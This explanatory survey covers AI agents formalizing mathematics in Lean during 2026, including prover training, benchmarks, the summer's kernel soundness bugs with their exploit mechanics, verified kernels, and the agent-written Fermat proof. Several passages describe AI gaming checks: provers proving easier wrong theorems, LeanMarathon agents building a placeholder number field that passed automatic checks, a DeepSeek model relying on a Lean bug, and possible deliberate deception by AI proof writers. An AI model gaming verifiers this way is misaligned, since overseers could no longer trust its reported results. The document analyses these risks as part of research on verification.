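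Theo and LeanMarathon both prevent a proving agent from changing the theorem statement it is working on. A tool in Theo accepts a proof only if the statement still matches the approved one character for character. This stops an agent from making the theorem easier, but it also preserves any error in the approved statement.

### Training a model to prove the right theorem

*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trains Leanstral-1.5, an open-weight model with 119 billion parameters, to state the right theorem as well as prove it. Training usually rewards a prover when Lean accepts its code, even if it proved the wrong theorem. In AIProver, a complete proof of the wrong theorem earns 0.30 points out of 1, while an unfinished proof of the right theorem earns 0.50. A program checks whether the theorem is right by trying to prove it equivalent to a reference version.

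The group also improved the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and controls what happens after each step. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the harness using reports of earlier failures, and the group kept the versions that raised the average score. The group alternated these rewrites with further training of the model.

The group tested the systems on 771 theorems with long proofs. Almost all came from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, and none had a public Lean version. Each system had four attempts per theorem. The original model in a basic harness produced a complete proof of the right theorem for 15.7% of them, and AIProver did so for 36.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 41.9% alone and 79.8% when it could hand Lean work to AIProver. AIProver alone is still well short of the best systems, but it costs only about $0.32 an attempt and is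 useful to a stronger model.

The test also shows that code can compile without fully proving the intended theorem. One rival system's code compiled for all 771 theorems, but only 72.5% were complete proofs of the right theorem. Another's compiled for 99.2%, but only 27.4% were correct. Language models judged correctness using four comparisons that each formalization had to pass, so the exact figures are less certain than those from Paper2Lean's human audit.

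### Assuming earlier results

Formalizing every earlier theorem a paper cites can take far more work than formalizing its new argument, so Theo can declare a cited theorem as an axiom, labelled with its source. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare this to refereeing, since a referee usually checks a paper's own arguments but not the proofs of everything it cites. They applied Theo to the main results of seven papers. Five appeared at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two came from OpenAI.

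| Result | Assumed beyond Lean's standard axioms | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest direct-sum conjecture in communication complexity is false | nothing | $1,697 |
| The median is a good way to choose a facility's location | nothing | $1,240 |
| Cheap fractional covers give cheap ordinary covers | a bound from the paper itself | $688 |
| Some probability sequences are hard to reconstruct from damaged samples | two analytic facts | $2,609 |
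| Six moments identify a mixture of two bell curves | three earlier theorems | $4,527 |
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false | two earlier theorems | $2,481 |
| Every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover | three earlier theorems | $438 |

When a proof assumes cited results as axioms, the kernel checks only that the main theorem follows from those axioms as written in Lean. A reader has to compare each axiom with the publication it came from. Kevin Buzzard had shown, by reading Aleph Prover's early unit-distance proof, that agents can misstate such assumptions. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues checked Theo's two assumptions for the same theorem against the sources by hand.

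Assuming earlier results makes many more papers practical to formalize. LeanMarathon forbids extra axioms and failed on the unit-distance paper. Its agents needed number theory that Mathlib lacks, so they wrote an imitation number field with placeholder values. It compiled and passed the automatic checks, but later steps needed the properties of a genuine number field, and the run never reached the theorem. Theo assumed the theorems of Golod–Shafarevich and Shafarevich and formalized the same paper in 14,831 lines. Sol's version, which assumed nothing, had taken 1.2 million lines. Some of that difference is probably due to style, since Aleph Prover used about 33,000 lines with the same two assumptions.

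If another project later proves a theorem that Theo assumed as an axiom, that proof can replace the axiom. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues call this "paper chaining". It works only if the two projects state the theorem in compatible ways. Registries of separate formalizations have the same compatibility problem.

### The gap in a STOC proof

The third result in the table comes from a 2025 paper by Pham, and its axiom is not an earlier theorem. A cover of a family of subsets of a finite set is a collection of sets such that every member of the family contains at least one of them. A fractional cover gives each set a weight from 0 to 1, and the weights of the sets contained in each member must add up to at least 1. A set with m elements contributes p^m to the cover's total, multiplied by its weight in the fractional case.

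Suppose a fractional cover costs at most 1/2 and uses only sets with at most t elements. By Pham's theorem, there is then an ordinary cover that also costs at most 1/2 when its cost is calculated with cp/log t in place of p, for some constant c.

Part of the proof bounds a number by counting, using a map that must reach every object in question. The paper uses Lemma 2.6 to show that it does. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues report that Theo found a family for which Lemma 2.6 is false and that a computer verified the counterexample. The map can therefore miss some objects, so the count doesn't prove the bound. Experts confirmed the gap. Theo could not find another proof, so it assumed the bound and proved the rest.

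The theorem may still be true, as the group says, but the formal version does not prove it, because its axiom assumes the step that failed. A reader could not tell this from the number of axioms. Pham's result has only one, while the result about bell curves has three, but those three have published proofs that nobody has found fault with.

LeanMarathon's agents also found and repaired a gap in the paper about irrational sums. One step of the proof needs a_n ≥ eⁿ for every n in a range that ends at R + 1. The choice of R guarantees this at R + 1 but not at R, where the paper explicitly allows a smaller value. A worker reported the problem, and the refiner changed an earlier lemma to cover that case. Zhang and colleagues say the original conclusion then followed.

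### What a page costs

Gloeckle and colleagues roughly estimate that formalizing the textbook cost about $100,000, or $200 a page. An agent resends its conversation to the model at every step, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has stored. The group's logs didn't record how often this discount applied. The estimate assumes that it applied throughout and that all agents ran for a similar number of steps. Without the discount, the cost would have been $430,000.

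The group says that the cost is equal to or lower than the salaries of human experts, but gives no salary figure. Older estimates of formalization speed allow a rough check. At a week per page, 500 pages would take about ten work-years, so $100,000 would come to $10,000 per work-year. At a page a day, the best rate that Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison had thought possible, the book would take about two work-years, or $50,000 per work-year. Experts usually cost more than that, so the claim is plausible. At the undiscounted price, the claim would hold only if people worked at the slower rate. None of these figures includes the time of the researchers who built and supervised the system.

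Around half of the text that the agents processed was in runs cut short by restarts or technical faults. The group expected to reduce the cost by a factor of three to ten without a better model, and later projects suggest that this was realistic. Paper2Lean used about 2.2 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) on 411 pages, while the textbook took 84 billion for about 500. The comparison favors Paper2Lean, which used a newer model and could use a 48,000-line library of background results that the group had prepared. It also leaves out the tokens used to shorten the proofs.

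The price also depends on how people pay. Formalizing Theo's seven papers would have cost $13,681 at list prices, but Soltani Moakhar and colleagues paid about $1,200 by using a $200 monthly subscription. An academic group can afford that, at least while companies offer such subscriptions.

### Where models stood in November 2026

The studies so far used different models on different material, which makes them hard to compare. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses. Human experts wrote and checked the formal statements, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can translate a statement. Each agent received the statement and the textbook's proof, and had to write a Lean proof and any missing definitions and lemmas. It could spend up to $200 on each task. Comparator and an independent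 kernel checked the results.

When a conversation became too long for a model to process at once, the harness replaced it with a summary and let the agent continue. The last column of the table shows how many tasks a model solved before this happened.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 341 | Solved before the first summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 176 |
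| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 |

All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved any of another 59. Only GPT-6 Astra solved a further 66, and it missed just one task that another model solved. DeepSeek's model was usually the cheapest on the tasks that all nine solved, even though it needed many more steps.

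Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model can build the missing definitions and lemmas. In Astra's successful solutions, 94% of the code that the proofs used was in supporting material, and almost three-quarters of the solutions introduced new definitions. The longer Astra's solution to a task was, the fewer models solved that task. The same tasks tended to be hard for different models, with little sign that models specialized in fields such as algebra or analysis.

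Fields still differed a lot in difficulty. Astra solved all 25 tasks from a course on high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 on elliptic curves. Missing background in Mathlib may explain much of this, but the study doesn't prove it, since a solution can also be long because the argument is hard.

Feedback from Lean made the largest difference. On the 230 tasks with a single missing proof, Sol solved 163 when it could run Lean and revise its work, and 6 when it had to answer in one attempt. In a trial with 72 tasks, removing the special search tool for Mathlib had almost no effect, since agents could still search the files.

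Removing the textbook also made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with it and 200 without it. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to how much mathematics the models already know. The written source seems to matter much more for a new research paper, because its argument can't have been in the training data. One sign of this is LeanMarathon's early failure, when the refiner had to repair a proof without seeing the paper.

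## Summer 2026: faults in the proof checker and their repair

All the systems that turn papers into Lean code depend on the kernel to reject invalid proofs. In July and August 2026, people using AI models found several soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel. One bug let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture pass both the official kernel and an outdated version of an independent one. Lean's developers had fixed the known bugs by mid-September, and in October they began shipping Lean with a kernel that has a formal proof of its consistency.

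### Why one false theorem is enough

Suppose that somebody proves 0 = 1. For any numbers a and b, multiplying both sides by a − b gives 0 = a − b, so a = b and all numbers are equal. The same thing happens with propositions in general. Lean has a proposition called `False`, a type with no objects, which nobody should be able to prove. A proof by cases that starts from `False` has no cases to deal with, so it is complete at once:

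```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Anyone who can get a proof of `False` past the kernel needs only one more line to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem or its negation, and the axiom list can still look normal. A small mistake in a rarely used part of the kernel can therefore be enough to allow such proofs.

A fault in the kernel doesn't affect proofs that never use the faulty part, and people can check them again with a repaired version. All the kernel faults of that summer required deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from strangers and for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

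### From Rocq to Lean

Lean had a good soundness record until July 2026. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a Lean kernel, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of the language, during its release history. In March 2026, people using AI to look for bugs found seven kernel bugs in Rocq but none of that kind in Lean's official kernel.

On July 22 the Lean FRO released a repair for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean FRO's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only from a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is code, such as a tactic, that runs inside Lean while it processes a file. A malicious metaprogram already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug didn't affect Comparator, which exports a proof and checks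 it separately.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug did affect Comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The "disproof" passed the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

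Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained what had gone wrong a week later. As de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes it, the official kernel made its mistake with nested inductive types. An inductive type is one defined by listing the ways to build its objects. A harmless nested example is

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree is a node with a possibly empty list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because `Tree` appears inside another type, `List`, so the kernel generates an auxiliary type for lists of trees. Some types also have parameters that play no part in building their objects. The kernel left these parameters out of the auxiliary type and so never checked the expressions supplied for them. An attacker could supply a meaningless expression and use it to prove `False`.

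Lean's front end, which translates source code for the kernel, would have caught the bad expression in ordinary code, but a metaprogram can bypass it and send a definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, which de Moura considered misguided. An attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or modify memory, so the kernel has to reject bad expressions wherever they come from.

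Nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped, but its old version had an unrelated fault. When an expression extracted one component from a larger object, the old version didn't verify the name of the object's type. Kumar's proof had such an expression in the skipped position, so the official kernel never inspected it and the old nanoda wrongly accepted it.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later. Lean FRO's release notes from that day, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), advised anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

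Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug independently, and it was fixed only a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation: models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

### The August faults

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The notes for the August 10 release, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. Two of these could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Selsam reported three more, found with OpenAI's internal models, and the developers fixed them in the September release.

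Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes those three. One involved the answers that the kernel stores, to save time, when it checks whether two expressions are equal. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal too. That is correct for mathematical equality, but the kernel's test sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions, so its answer about A and C could depend on what it had compared before. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different false proofs.

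Another fault was in the kernel's safeguard against reading data out of proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if somebody could read a number out of a proof, two proofs containing 0 and 1 would give 0 = 1. The kernel skipped the safeguard when it couldn't determine whether something was a proposition.

The remaining fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports compiled Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to delete it. An attacker could make a 32-bit counter overflow so that the runtime deleted an object still in use, then turn the resulting corruption into a proof of `False`. The attack needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

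### When independent kernels fail together

In slides from June, Lean FRO (2026) argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in a thousand invalid proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million invalid proofs. The summer's faults show when this calculation is reasonable.

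| Fault in the official kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | only an outdated version fooled, through an unrelated fault | same fault |
| Stored comparisons | rejected the false proofs | no result reported |
| Proofs confused with data | accepted the false proof | believed unaffected |
| Overflowing counter | unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime | uses Lean's runtime, so possibly exposed |

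Mario Carneiro's kernel lean4lean failed on the Collatz proof because its treatment of inductive types was ported from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena site describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". Separately written kernels can also share a mistake, because programmers who work from the same description of Lean's logic can overlook the same awkward case. Bailey wrote nanoda in a different language, and it still had the same mistake about proofs and data.

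The available kernels therefore give less protection than their number suggests. Breitner (2026) counted five checkers in the Arena in February, three of them complete, serious implementations. By early December there were 36, but some are variants of others. For example, sonanoda is an experimental version of nanoda that skips some comparisons.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that nobody is looking for faults. An attacker can fool two unrelated kernels by finding a bug in each and combining them in one proof, as the Collatz disproof did. The total difficulty is then roughly the sum of the two searches, not their product. If one kernel is out of date, its bug may already be public. Independent kernels are still worth running, but they protect much better against accidents than against a capable attacker with time to search.

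Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, was more sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Such cases appeared in August, when nanoda rejected false proofs that the official kernel accepted. But Selsam was already looking for faults in the official kernel, so nanoda confirmed known bugs and did not expose new ones.

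Paulson's main objection was that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and related systems, the developers derive inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms. This takes a lot of tedious work, but the kernel checks each derivation like any other proof, so a mistake in one can't create a contradiction. Lean has the rules for inductive types built into its kernel, where the Collatz bug occurred. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommended the older systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light whose kernel has itself been verified.

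### A kernel with a proof of its own

Breitner agreed that more checkers and tests would not be enough. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026), he recalls asking Claude on July 30 to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on set theory. A few weeks later the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it had to construct so many additional proofs as it ran that it was too slow for practical use.

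He abandoned the approach but kept a useful by-product, a program that can rebuild any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and prove that the result behaves correctly. This is close to what Paulson wanted Lean's developers to do, although the program works outside the official kernel.

Breitner's next kernel, con-leche, doesn't need a separate justification for each step, because a single proof covers everything it could accept. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

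In such a model, each Lean type corresponds to a set, and each object of the type corresponds to a member of that set. Lean treats propositions as types, so a proof corresponds to a member of its proposition's set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, because that would give the empty set a member. The argument rules out any programming mistake in con-leche's checking code that would let it accept such a proof, including mistakes nobody has thought to test for.

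On Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and, using eight threads, checks it all in about 100 seconds. Since October, Lean has included con-leche alongside nanoda, lean4lean and con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche. The command `lake check --paranoid` checks a project with all four and the official kernel. In November, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that con-leche, nanoda and lean4lean had accepted that proof.

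### What the consistency proof assumes

The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Carneiro's earlier work, on which the model is based, used ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus axioms that certain very large infinite sets exist. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have studied these axioms for decades without finding a contradiction, so this assumption is probably one of the smaller risks.

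The official kernel checks the proof that con-leche is sound. This looks circular, because a faulty kernel might have accepted an invalid proof. Having con-leche check the proof itself would not help much, because a checker that accepted everything would accept that proof too.

But the circularity is less serious than it looks. For the official kernel to accept a mistaken consistency proof, the proof would have to exploit a fault in the kernel. The known faults all needed carefully constructed input, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. This argument is weaker against deliberate deception by the AI system that wrote the proof, but unrelated kernels can check the same proof. The Arena's test inputs include one named con-leche, presumably its exported code and proof. The kiota kernel, which was written from scratch, accepts this input. People must also read the consistency theorem's formal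 statement.

Even a correct proof covers only con-leche's Lean code, not the machine code that a computer runs. Lean's compiler produces the machine code, which depends on Lean's runtime, including a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The overflowing counter was a fault in that runtime. *Who watches the watchers* describes another memory bug there, which AI-driven testing of lean-zip had exposed in April. Ten agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, and proved it correct, but their proofs did not cover the runtime.

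The security company Trail of Bits found a related problem during a code-review experiment with GPT-5.6. Lean's function for cutting out part of a text gave one answer when evaluated from its definition and another when run as compiled code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows how this contradiction produced a short "proof" of the theorem, with Lean's check marks beside it. The proof relied on the result of compiled code, which added an extra axiom to its axiom list, so this was not a kernel bug.

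To reduce this kind of risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved with a tool called Aeneas that the Rust version, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof that gets past con-leche because of such a fault should fail in con-ron. The two kernels share the same logic, but the consistency proof covers it. If both run on the same computer, a fault in its processor or operating system could affect both. Neither proof covers hardware, but running the kernels on different machines would reduce this risk.

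### Have AI agents exploited these bugs unasked?

On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard describes a sceptical argument that a Lean check is weak evidence that a proof is correct, because Lean has had a soundness bug and may have others, and AI systems cheat to get rewards. He replies that this is too simple. Much depends on whether an agent asked for a proof would look for a bug instead.

Breitner wrote on December 3 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. His account is useful evidence because he has worked on many of the repairs, but he can't see what happens while companies train their models. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post from September, points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately or models found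 some while trying to earn a reward.

An older case doesn't fit neatly into either category. Rute (2025) noted in May that some solutions published for a DeepSeek model relied on a Lean bug that checking the axioms would have caught. Nobody had seen the model's reasoning, and Rute thought it might have treated the faulty step as legitimate. A model can thus learn to use a bug during training without being asked to look for one or having anything like an intention to deceive.

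The September post also announced a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, who wrote it. Max bet that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result would pass Comparator and that experienced Lean users would need at least 48 hours to find that it was flawed. The flaw could be in the formal statement or in Lean itself. Thomas expected more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI systems, but bet that people would find the flaw sooner. The bad definition in the Collatz disproof, for example, causes an error when it is written out as ordinary Lean code and read back in, and Lean users can run that test automatically on every definition in a project. Thomas's argument is strongest when people already suspect a proof, and much weaker for a huge library that nobody has a particular reason to examine.

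### Proofs of fifty million lines

Such libraries are becoming common. De Moura's October post puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines, Tau Ceti at more than 3 million and Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem at more than 13 million. A repository for a single result in information theory, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has more than 50 million. People in the Lean community are proposing mathematical libraries of over a billion lines.

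Using an external kernel currently means exporting a whole development to a text file and checking it from the beginning. Mathlib's export file is 5.9 gigabytes. If file size grows in proportion to the number of lines, 50 million lines would need about 118 gigabytes and a billion lines about 2.4 terabytes. At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, checking a billion lines would take about 11 hours on eight threads, if the computer had enough memory. That is manageable for a finished proof but too slow for a library that agents change every few minutes.

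De Moura writes that the current method does not scale to developments of this size. He wants a more compact binary format for exported proofs and external kernels that can check a change without starting again. Until then, the largest AI-written projects will be the hardest to check with several kernels, even though they are also the hardest for people to inspect by hand.

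## September and October 2026: Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups

In September 2025, Jason Rute doubted that Gauss's approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem. A year later, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that its agents had written in 11 days. On October 26, 2026, Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The classification's proof is probably the longest that people have ever written. Few mathematicians doubted either theorem, so the Fermat project matters mainly as evidence of what agents can formalize. The classification project also exposed errors in papers that specialists had relied on for decades.

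### Two routes to Fermat's Last Theorem

Even the original proof was hard to check. Andrew Wiles presented it in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year closing it, with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

Kevin Buzzard's project has funding from October 2024 to September 2029 but aims to formalize only part of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In his slides *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard compares this to formalizing the papers by Wiles and Taylor, about 150 pages, without formalizing their references, though he follows a newer proof based on ideas of Khare and Wintenberger. He and his colleagues spent most of 2025 showing that a certain space of highly symmetric functions is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so the project could have assumed it, but Buzzard wanted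 some of the main ingredients in Mathlib.

Anthropic's agents followed the older route from the 1990s. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c and some prime p of at least 5. These exponents are enough because Fermat and Euler settled the exponents 4 and 3, and every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. The numbers define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), known as the Frey curve. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, the kind of function that Viazovska used for sphere packing. Each of these forms has a level, a whole number that roughly measures its complexity. Theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that a matching form of level 2 exists. There are no forms of the required kind at level 2, so a, b and c can't exist.

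To prove that the curve is modular, Wiles starts with a small part of it, the points that give zero when multiplied by 3. A theorem of Langlands and Tunnell connects these points to a modular form, and Wiles extends the connection to the whole curve. If the points for 3 don't satisfy the conditions he needs, he uses the points for 5. Mathlib lacked many of the objects in this argument, so the agents had to define them before they could state the theorems.

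### Why the first attempts failed

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, started the project to see whether Claude could make any progress. According to Anthropic, the first attempts had some early success, but the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Excluding boilerplate, only about 7% of the final proof's code comes from these attempts. Columbia's DAPLab (2026) adds that the agents duplicated each other's work.

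The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform Peng's group had built for large formalizations. The usual method, in which many agents fill `sorry` placeholders in a shared set of files, has two problems at this scale. Whenever an agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile the files that depend on it, even if only a proof has changed. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with each other, so it is hard to divide the work cleanly.

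*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains its solution with a 2019 theorem by Hao Huang. The corners of an n-dimensional cube are the strings of n zeros and ones, and two corners are neighbors if they differ in one place. Huang proved that any set containing more than half of the corners has a corner with at least √n neighbors in the set. For n = 4, any 9 of the 16 corners include one with at least two neighbors among the 9.

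The proof combines three lemmas:

1. A certain 16 × 16 matrix, whose nonzero entries are 1 or −1 and mark the pairs of neighbors, has the eigenvalue 2 eight times and −2 eight times.
2. Deleting seven rows and the matching columns leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at least the eighth largest of the original, which is 2.
3. Some corner in the set has at least as many neighbors there as the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix.

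On Prove2Me, an agent can prove Huang's theorem from the statements of these lemmas before anyone has proved them. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. Each lemma then becomes a separate task that an agent can work on without downloading or compiling the main theorem. When the last lemma has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

This resembles a blueprint, but Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in different files. A new proof doesn't change the statement that other files import, so those files don't need recompiling. The statements are also permanent, so if an agent disproves one, somebody has to post a corrected version as a new statement. This happened during the work on Huang's theorem, when one agent relied on a lemma that another disproved. The first agent added the missing condition, and the new lemma completed that part of the proof.

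The links between statements form a graph, which agents used during the Fermat run to choose what to prove next. An agent whose earlier work no longer fitted in its context could read the project's state from the graph. Each statement also has a plain-language description. Agents search these descriptions before adding anything new, so they can find a lemma without guessing the name another agent gave it.

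Changing the platform probably made a large difference, since Anthropic's own earlier attempts had failed. But the evidence comes from people who built or used Prove2Me, and they haven't published a test that keeps the model fixed and changes only the platform. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their smaller projects.

### Eleven days in August

The run began in the early hours of August 7, 2026. Dozens of agents wrote statements, checked each other's statements and proved them, using an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion tokens of output, or around 570 for every non-boilerplate line of the finished proof. A line of Lean contains far fewer tokens than that, so most of the output must have been reasoning, failed attempts and messages.

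People wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic gives two examples of Peng's instructions: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." Both set priorities without explaining how to prove anything. The agents did have detailed written sources, mainly Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's exposition of the proof. The agents also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalization of a special case.

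The log in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents badly overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished the part they needed that evening. The plan had also allowed weeks for a step that an agent completed on the tenth day in a little over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

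Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones. Some got past a first reviewer. Less than two hours before the end, an agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The reviewer had assumed that two maps must be equal if they agree after multiplication by a number r. But different maps can agree after multiplication, just as 10° and 190° are different angles on a circle but both give 20° when doubled. The reviewer recognized the mistake and decided to post a correction. The excerpts in the log are good evidence that such errors occurred, but they don't show how often, because Claude chose most of them.

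At 10 p.m. on August 17, the last open statement was proved, and within a minute the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. It has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without boilerplate.

### Compiling and reusing the proof

That night, one agent told its readers to say "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me compiles each proof using only the statements of the theorems it cites, so this check alone can't rule out circular reasoning. If theorem A cites B and B cites A, both proofs can pass even though neither theorem has been established.

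The team recompiled every theorem outside the platform the next morning and built the whole proof as a single Lean project the day after. The build confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator then checked the final statement, and the independent kernel nanoda, slightly modified for speed, accepted every declaration. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a reader doesn't have to check the definitions of modular curves or anything else inside the proof to know that it proves the right theorem.

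Buzzard reviewed the proof and confirmed that it assumes only the axioms of mathematics. Compiling it from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Few mathematicians have such a machine in their office, but they can rent one. The compilation uses about 560 hours of processor time, so an eight-core computer with enough memory would need almost three days.

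Buzzard also concluded that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon". The agents did build one layer of theory on another, which is strong evidence against his earlier doubts that they could handle definitions. Other people will find the code harder to build on, because its versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles and Langlands–Tunnell cover only the cases the proof needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Some definitions are also too narrow. For example, the code defines modularity for a particular equation of a curve, while mathematicians normally treat it as a property of the curve itself.

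About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project. Claude found that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. More than 300 files contained the same basic lemma. Updating Lean and Mathlib by three versions had changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% had needed individual repairs. The faults are similar to those people found in Gauss's code a year earlier, but on a much larger scale. Claude suggested that people could use the files as a reference when writing general versions for Mathlib, which is more realistic than copying them.

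On September 9, a post on the blog Computational Complexity noted that the formalization had "hardly caused a stir". By then, people had seen agents formalize several large proofs, and almost everyone already believed the theorem.

### Formalization on consumer subscriptions

Anthropic hasn't said what the Fermat run would cost an outsider, but smaller projects now cost very little. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude Max subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes in three days, with the agents working together entirely through Prove2Me. Chen and colleagues price such plans at about $200 a month, so three subscriptions for one month cost about $600.

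Other contributors to Prove2Me had similar results in the summer. In 13 days, six agents on two subscriptions formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, which choose between options with uncertain rewards. They wrote 151,000 lines of Lean for $400. The combinatorics textbook that Meta's researchers had formalized a few months earlier took slightly fewer lines and cost about $100,000. However, Meta's estimate uses list prices for an older model, while the $400 is a flat subscription fee that may not cover the AI companies' computing costs.

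### What the classification says

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Mathematicians can break a finite group down into simple groups, roughly as they break a number down into primes. The rotations of the cube break down into three simple groups with 2 elements each and one with 3, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24. Simple groups can also be larger, and the number of elements doesn't have to be prime. For example, the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron form a simple group.

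The classification states that every finite simple group belongs to this list:

- the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides;
- the alternating groups, which consist of half of the rearrangements of n objects, for n of at least 5;
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, built from finite number systems;
- 26 sporadic groups that fit into none of these families.

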